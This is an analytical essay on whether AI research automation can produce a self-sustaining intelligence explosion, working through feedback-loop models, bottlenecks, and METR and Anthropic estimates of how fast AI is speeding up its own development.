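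In a simplified case with two sectors, software and hardware, the amount of AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by the computing power that a fixed budget buys. An improvement in either therefore adds AI labour to research in both sectors. Each sector's contribution to the loop is its returns to research multiplied by the share of its research effort that AI supplies. Growth accelerates if the two contributions add up to more than 1, which can happen even if each is less than 1.

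If AI does all software research and the returns are 0.75, software alone stays below the threshold of 1. If AI also supplies 5% of the effort in chip research, where the historical figures imply returns of about 5, chips add 5% of 5, or 0.25, which brings the total to 1. If AI supplied 10% of the effort, the total would be 1.25. This calculation treats the number of transistors on a chip as a measure of computing power per dollar.

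Davidson and colleagues report a similar effect in a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if further tasks are automated fast enough.

This result holds in the model and depends on strong assumptions. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, and its calibration uses trends from a period when people did most of the research. Growth can become infinite only if the generation time falls towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. The simulation is more informative about the importance of loops outside software than about what will happen within six years.

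The loops outside software are also likely to be slower, since a new chip has to be manufactured before it can run any AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore leave the larger economic loops out of their main calculation. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine tenths of whom reported that AI had not affected their firms' productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If the wider economy responds this slowly, it may not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments in AI research. But an AI company's revenue can grow much faster than the economy, so the loop through its budget could be stronger.

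### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas with experiments, which require computing power. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can run only a hundred large experiments at a time, another million researchers may add little. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

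The effect on the threshold depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Suppose a 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by only 0.5%, because experiments account for the other half. If the number of experiments stays fixed, growth accelerates only if

0.5 × λ/β > 1

In the example with β = 0.4, the left side is 0.75, so growth that would have accelerated now slows down. If labour accounted for a third of research effort, λ/β would have to exceed 3 for growth to accelerate.

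These calculations assume that labour's contribution stays the same as AI researchers multiply. If researchers can't do much without experiments, labour's contribution shrinks towards zero, and the loop fades. If good reasoning can replace many experiments, the threshold stays closer to 1.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily compute and cognitive labor replace each other, using changes in their relative prices. In a paper with Cunningham and other colleagues, they describe the findings as inconclusive.

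One possible reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If training a test model takes half as much, a laboratory can run twice as many tests on the same chips. In the example, AI labour and experiments would then both grow with efficiency, and the condition would again be λ/β > 1.

This reply works only if experiments can stay the same size. If researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the newest ones, and those keep growing, the savings disappear. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger training runs require more computing power for experiments. The disagreement therefore depends on how well results from small models predict what happens in large ones, which laboratories could investigate.

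### Training runs and data

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they help. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining improved by about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

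where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, from 100 to 1,000, adds nothing until T rises as well. A loop that improved only algorithms would stall there.

But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their companies kept building larger computers. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well without larger computers. Past progress can't show how successful that search would be.

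Data could run short too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge that attributes most algorithmic progress to better data. Filtering pretraining text seems to bring a one-time gain, but the supply of practice tasks for reinforcement learning looks easier to expand, since AI systems could help design them. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an analysis suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they have. If so, data is less likely to become a bottleneck.

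### Limits on parallel research

Even with enough computing power, adding researchers doesn't always speed up progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers who want to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many join the project, they can't finish in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times.

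In the standard model, λ can be below 1, which means that adding researchers speeds up research less than proportionally, but enough researchers can still bring it to any speed. If λ is 0.6, research becomes 1,000 times as fast with 100,000 times as many researchers. Trammell objects that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Raising this limit requires what he calls parallelization technology, such as better simulators or better ways of coordinating AI agents.

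Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 AI researchers and their number grows tenfold each year. Its coordination tools let up to 10,000 work together usefully, and this limit doubles each year.

| Years elapsed | AI researchers | Limit on useful researchers | Share usefully employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 40% |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 8% |

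The limit has no effect in the first year, so that year's data would contain no information about it. By the third year, progress depends almost entirely on how fast the coordination tools improve.

Trammell describes three possible outcomes. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard model's prediction still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

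This weakens past growth rates as evidence for an explosion more than as evidence against one. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, Trammell's model also predicts no explosion from fixed computing power. If algorithms have improved faster, an explosion remains uncertain, because the past data come from research groups that were small enough to coordinate.

AI researchers have some advantages over people here. They can share code and experiment logs instantly, and new copies need no training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in the number that can work together. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, although developers may eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

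Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and he regards the size of this obstacle as an open empirical question. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents begin to duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

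### Losses between one model and the next

An improvement in AI research also has to survive the process of building the next model. An AI-written program may fail its tests, a promising experiment may wait weeks for a reviewer, and a technique that works on one model may not help its successor. Burtsev calls the fraction that survives "operational closure", and multiplies the strength of feedback by it. With χ as this fraction, his threshold number in the standard model becomes

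R = χλ/β

When β is 0.4 and λ is 0.6, the loop falls below the threshold if more than a third of each gain is lost.

The fraction depends on more than how much of the work AI systems do by themselves. Burtsev notes that it can be high if people quickly check and use the systems' output, and low even for a fully autonomous system if nobody can safely run what it produces. It may also fall as research speeds up and reviewers can't keep pace. Replacing human reviewers with AI systems could remove this delay, but only if those systems can reliably recognise good research.

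Losses can also come from outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. If AI progress still depends on more computing power, such opposition would slow the loop even if automated research worked perfectly.

### Gains that stay narrow

A loop in AI research needs only the capabilities that help to improve algorithms, so it could accelerate without making AI much more capable elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues call these capabilities narrow and distinguish them from broad capabilities, which affect the economy. AI systems might become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient, where results are easy to check, while improving slowly at tasks such as running a business or judging which scientific questions matter.

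Broad capabilities also accelerate only if gains in efficiency keep carrying over to them. Suppose the total elasticity of the research loop is 1.2, so that algorithmic efficiency accelerates, but each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the link to broad capabilities by 0.3%. Cunningham and colleagues add the two effects to get 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. This is below 1, so the growth rate of broad capabilities falls even as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises.

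They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. A narrow one could still have large effects in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the results. It could also spread if an AI system searching for ways to raise test scores discovered a method that lets models learn new tasks from very little data, which would help in almost every field.

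This objection doesn't stop the loop. It concerns the step from faster AI research to Good's conclusion that machines would surpass people at everything.

### How long the conditions would have to last

An explosion requires all of these conditions to hold through many improvements. In the accelerating example, efficiency has risen about a thousandfold after ten doublings, but growth is only four times as fast as at the start. A loop that drops below the threshold after two or three doublings would produce a noticeable speed-up, but a far smaller one than Good described.

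Burtsev shows how this could happen in a model where research gets harder as capability approaches a limit. The scale runs from 0 at present to 1 at the limit, and difficulty rises at a rate of 2/(1 − x) when capability is x. If the strength of feedback stays at 3, then

R = 1.5(1 − x)

R starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 when capability is a third of the way to the limit. Progress continues after that, but further improvements no longer amplify themselves. A new approach to AI could move the limit further away, and R might then rise above 1 again.

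This is the hardest part of the argument to test, because it concerns systems that nobody has built. But it doesn't have to hold forever. Ord points out that a model of explosive growth can be wrong about infinity and still be right about a large range of capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues write that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable. A modest version of Good's conclusion therefore needs much less evidence than the original, because it requires only that the loop stay above the threshold for a while.

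### What experts expect

People who forecast this loop often answer different questions. In an August 2025 pilot study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The experts' median estimate was a 20% chance that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

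In May 2026, Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously will exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation, whereas the much less confident 2025 forecasts are about acceleration. An AI system could build its successor without human help even if each generation were harder to improve than the last. The 2025 forecasts are also more than a year old, and METR has since found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed.

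Cunningham and colleagues estimate that feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be strengthening. Ord expects that if growth does become faster than exponential, it will probably not be singular, meaning that it will not become infinite in a finite time. According to Ord, Ray Kurzweil, the futurist closely linked to the idea of a technological singularity, also found singular growth implausible and preferred the A ln A type of growth, which is faster than exponential but always finite.

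### A speed-up without an explosion

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress greatly for years. In the example with β = 0.8, suppose efficiency used to double every year, and AI systems then add enough research labour to make progress ten times as fast. With computing power fixed, the growth rate falls by about 13% each time efficiency doubles. It returns to its old level after about six and a half years, by which time efficiency has risen 100,000-fold, compared with about 90-fold at the old pace.

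Research could also become ten times faster and stay at that speed, without an explosion. In the ten-month project, AI systems could reduce nine months of work to almost nothing, but people would still need one month for the rest. Further improvements in AI would hardly shorten the project, so research would stay about ten times as fast as before. If efficiency used to double every year, it would now double about every five weeks and grow about a thousandfold in a year.

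Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid progress would leave less time to develop safeguards, and that laws and public institutions might not keep up. If AI progress became ten times faster, a government that took two years to pass a law would be regulating systems that had advanced as much in that time as they previously would have in twenty years.

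## How strong the loop in AI research is now

Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends partly on what the phrase means. The METR researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham compare its uses in a note on METR's website. All of these uses involve feedback from the capabilities of AI models to the improvement of models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk apply the term to any such feedback. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses it only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help.

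Recursive self-improvement has been going on for years by the loosest definition, but there is no public evidence that it has started by the strictest. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND Corporation paper, find that no AI system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. Lambert's definition depends on how strong the loop is, not on who does the work, so a laboratory could meet it even if staff check every result, and full automation would not guarantee meeting it.

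Whitfill and Cunningham avoid the term in their technical work for this reason, and ask instead how strong the feedback is. That depends on how much researchers' output rises when models improve, and on how much of the extra output leads to better models.

### From better models to more output

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR survey by Cunningham and colleagues, published in May, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold.

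By October, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated their speed-up at about 12-fold, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimates came from informal Slack polls. METR considers them very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people put little effort into their answers and individual speed-ups don't equal the company's overall speed-up. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

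A randomised controlled trial would be more convincing, but the best-known one, which METR ran in 2025, is out of date. It found that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data on how AI speeds up developers. But if the developers who benefit most refuse to work without AI in a control group, a trial will underestimate the gain.

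Anthropic's code records, which don't depend on anyone's impressions, show that the number of lines each engineer merged into its codebase per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level, and by May of that year Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

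Some of the extra work would also not have been worth a person's time. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would probably not have assigned anyone to this for four years, so it gained less than four years of useful work.

Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. The shared starting program makes the models' results comparable, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient that program was, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real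 models 52 times as fast. Code is also only part of research.

Deciding what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked several models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models seem useful for catching mistakes, but they are not yet a good replacement for the researcher's judgement.

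Anthropic also has internal data on how much of its research AI has taken over. Zvi reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated from these data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already does.

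### From more output to better models

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

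A twofold speed-up in progress is much smaller than the 12-fold productivity gain that employees feel. This is partly because total progress also depends on training models with more computing power, and growth in computing power didn't speed up. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Together they multiply effective compute 13.5-fold a year, and more than half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from training compute. For total progress to go twice as fast while training compute grows at its old pace, algorithms have to improve about 3.4 times as fast as before. These growth rates are industry-wide, so the figure for Anthropic could be different.

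The rest of the difference could come from work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of the work gets faster. If AI makes 77% of the work 12 times as fast, research as a whole becomes 3.4 times as fast. Even if that 77% took no time, research would be only 4.3 times as fast.

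Anthropic says it has already run into this limit. Engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and employees come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. Automated review may help somewhat. A retrospective test found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website before they reached users, leaving the rest for people or other safeguards to catch.

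METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it about 1.8-fold.

This is close to Anthropic's estimate in its public risk report in August, which put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The company was less definite in an unpublished version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, and it considered this more likely too high than too low, but it also thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

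The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters when a company's safety policy depends on a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

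### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A twofold speed-up doesn't show whether growth would keep accelerating if outside inputs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this with a rough calculation. They multiply three quantities:

strength of the loop = returns to research × extra research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms

The points are points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Growth sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

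The estimate of the returns to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort are both assumed to triple every year, so the ratio is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

The last quantity comes from comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them. Multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points, so doubling it adds about 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises scores as much as the same percentage increase in compute. On that assumption, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points.

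With returns of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least 1%. Each full point therefore has to raise effort by about 15% (1% / 0.065). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If AI made research four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain per point is

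ln 4/16 = 0.087

or about 9%. The loop's strength is then 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, so growth would not sustain its own acceleration. The inputs don't quite match, because the fourfold figure comes from employees who used Mythos Preview and not Opus 4.8.

The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Changed assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
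| none | 0.56 |
| AI makes researchers 2 times as productive instead of 4 | 0.28 |
| AI makes researchers 12 times as productive | 1.01 |
| researchers' work is only half of research effort, and experiments are the rest | 0.28 |
| algorithms improve 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 1.18 |
| algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| research effort grows 4.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 0.41 |
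| better algorithms help half as much as more compute does | 0.28 |

Two of these changes bring the loop's strength above the threshold of 1. The first is the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported in October. But they were using a newer model, probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and spreading the gain over more points would bring the strength back below 1.

The second is faster algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3-fold a year for pretraining alone and of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for the whole development process. Using the 10-fold estimate changes the loop's strength a lot, but another correction can cancel that change. If researchers' work is also only half of research effort, the strength falls to 0.59.

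The estimate of research effort is uncertain too. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI coding makes up even 5% of the cost of research and everything else triples every year, total effort grows about 4.5-fold a year, as in the table. The same progress would then have taken more effort, so the returns to research would be lower.

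The calculation also averages over more than a year, and the newest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Employees' estimates rose from about 6-fold for Mythos 5 to 12-fold for the latest internal model. If the two models are less than 4.5 points apart, the recent gain was above 15% per point. These estimates come from the Slack polls that METR distrusts, but Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

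### What a doubled pace implies

At first, METR's result may seem to contradict a loop strength of 0.56, because progress did speed up. But a loop below the threshold can also raise the pace, as long as outside inputs keep growing. Let G be the yearly growth of effective compute on a logarithmic scale, H the part that would occur without feedback, and S the strength of the loop. Once growth has settled,

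G = H + SG

so

G = H/(1 − S)

This is the formula for the singer's note in the lecture hall. With S at 0.56, progress eventually settles at about 2.3 times the speed it would have without feedback. A doubling corresponds to a strength of 0.5, and METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to strengths between 0.23 and 0.67, all below the threshold.

The true strength could be somewhat higher, because AI already helped with research during METR's comparison period. If S was 0.1 then, it would have to be 0.55 now for the pace to have doubled.

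A larger uncertainty is whether growth has settled. A loop above the threshold also passes through a twofold speed-up on its way to higher speeds, so a single measurement can't distinguish it from a loop that has settled at that pace. If the strength stays at about 0.5, Anthropic's pace should level off near its current value. If the pace rises to four or five times the old one without faster growth in outside inputs, the loop must have become stronger.

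METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, so it sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks "changed several times" (quoted by Zvi) as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

### The loop through revenue

AI can also speed up its own development even if people do all the research and write all the code, because revenue from better models pays for more computing power.

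Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue typically grows about threefold a year. Anthropic's has grown much faster, with a longer-term trend of about 10-fold a year. In the first three months of 2026 it tripled, according to Todd, which is an annualised rate of 81-fold.

We can measure this loop on the same scale. If companies spend all of their revenue on training compute, the loop sustains its own acceleration when each point on the index raises revenue by more than 15%. At the growth rates used earlier, effective compute grows 13.5-fold and models gain about 17 points a year. If revenue triples in a year, it grows by about 6.5% per point, and the loop's strength is 0.42. If revenue grows 10-fold instead, the strength is 0.88.

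Cunningham and colleagues' condition adds the strengths of the two loops when both operate. The research loop's 0.56 plus the revenue loop's 0.42 gives 0.98, just below the threshold of 1. Adding a term for revenue that pays for experiments and AI researchers would raise the total above 1.

But these figures are probably too high. The 0.56 relies on employees' own estimates, and the 0.42 treats all revenue growth as the result of better models, though some comes from customers who would have adopted AI anyway. A single company can also grow by taking customers from its rivals, which doesn't increase the industry's total budget. Todd thinks a crucial question is whether Anthropic can keep growing 10-fold a year once it has most of the market, or will slow to OpenAI's rate.

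Spending depends on investors as well as revenue. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest stock market debut ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The sale would let the company buy far more computing power than its current revenue could pay for. But this would strengthen the loop only if investors bought the shares because of better models.

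### Has progress really sped up?

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that the loop is close to the threshold. Writing in September, before METR's assessment, he estimated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. If he means the same kind of threshold, the loop's strength is 0.1 to 0.2. The calculation above gives 0.14 if AI makes researchers only 1.4 times as productive, the low end of METR's survey. A loop this weak would raise the pace of progress by 25% at most, so it could easily go unnoticed.

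Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects progress to be very rapid by the standards of almost any other technology. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He later argued that OpenAI's systems progress slowly on real research tasks. This argument is the best reason to doubt METR's result, because METR's index covers mostly well-defined tasks with easily checked answers.

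METR had data on unreleased models that Naam lacked. Including these models raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9-fold, from the 1.7-fold that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5. METR and Naam could therefore both be right about their own data. Anthropic may have doubled its pace on well-defined tasks while the harder parts of research have sped up much less. The loop would then be stronger for improving algorithms than for choosing research directions.

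AI laboratories say that AI is speeding up their work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish's reply to METR's assessment. He agreed with many of its conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how large the effect was. In his summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

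*2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports similar statements by Google's leaders. In October 2026, cofounder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up the training and release of Google's models and that he expected further acceleration over the next year.

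These people know far more about their companies' research than outsiders do, but they have reasons to make it sound fast. Investors reward signs of acceleration, and Pichai was speaking on an earnings call. None of the statements includes a figure that outsiders could check. By the loosest definition, Brin's remark would be true even if AI had sped Google up by only a few per cent.

### The missing data

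Much of this disagreement comes from a lack of data. Sarma and colleagues note that leading laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Cunningham and colleagues give a longer list of data that companies could measure and publish. The table shows how some of these data would help.

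| Missing data | What it would help to determine |
|---|---|
| computing power used to train models since 2024 | whether algorithms improve closer to 3-fold or 10-fold a year |
| yearly research spending on staff, experiments and AI use | how fast research effort grows, and how much of it AI can replace |
| share of technical advances that AI produced | how much of AI's output reaches the next model |
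| AI systems' results on real training problems | whether good test scores carry over to research |
| effect of better models on the cost of raising money | how strong the revenue loop is |

For the second item, Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public information about what laboratories spend on running AI systems for research. This figure will matter more as AI does more of the work. If a company doubled its progress by spending a hundred times as much on running AI researchers, that would be weaker evidence of a strong loop than if its spending had stayed the same.

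Companies already have much of this information. According to Zvi, Anthropic showed METR data that included the history of its algorithmic efficiency, computing power by type of work, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and records of which employees contributed to which advances. McCandlish said the company withheld details of what was driving the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

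This is a good reason to keep new techniques secret, but it applies less to broad figures. A company could report that its research effort had tripled in a year, or that AI use made up a tenth of its research costs, without revealing how its algorithms work. Competitors would still learn something about its priorities, but an independent evaluator could reduce that problem by collecting figures from several companies and publishing only the combined result.

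Anthropic planned to release its own analysis of the pace of its progress within weeks of METR's assessment.
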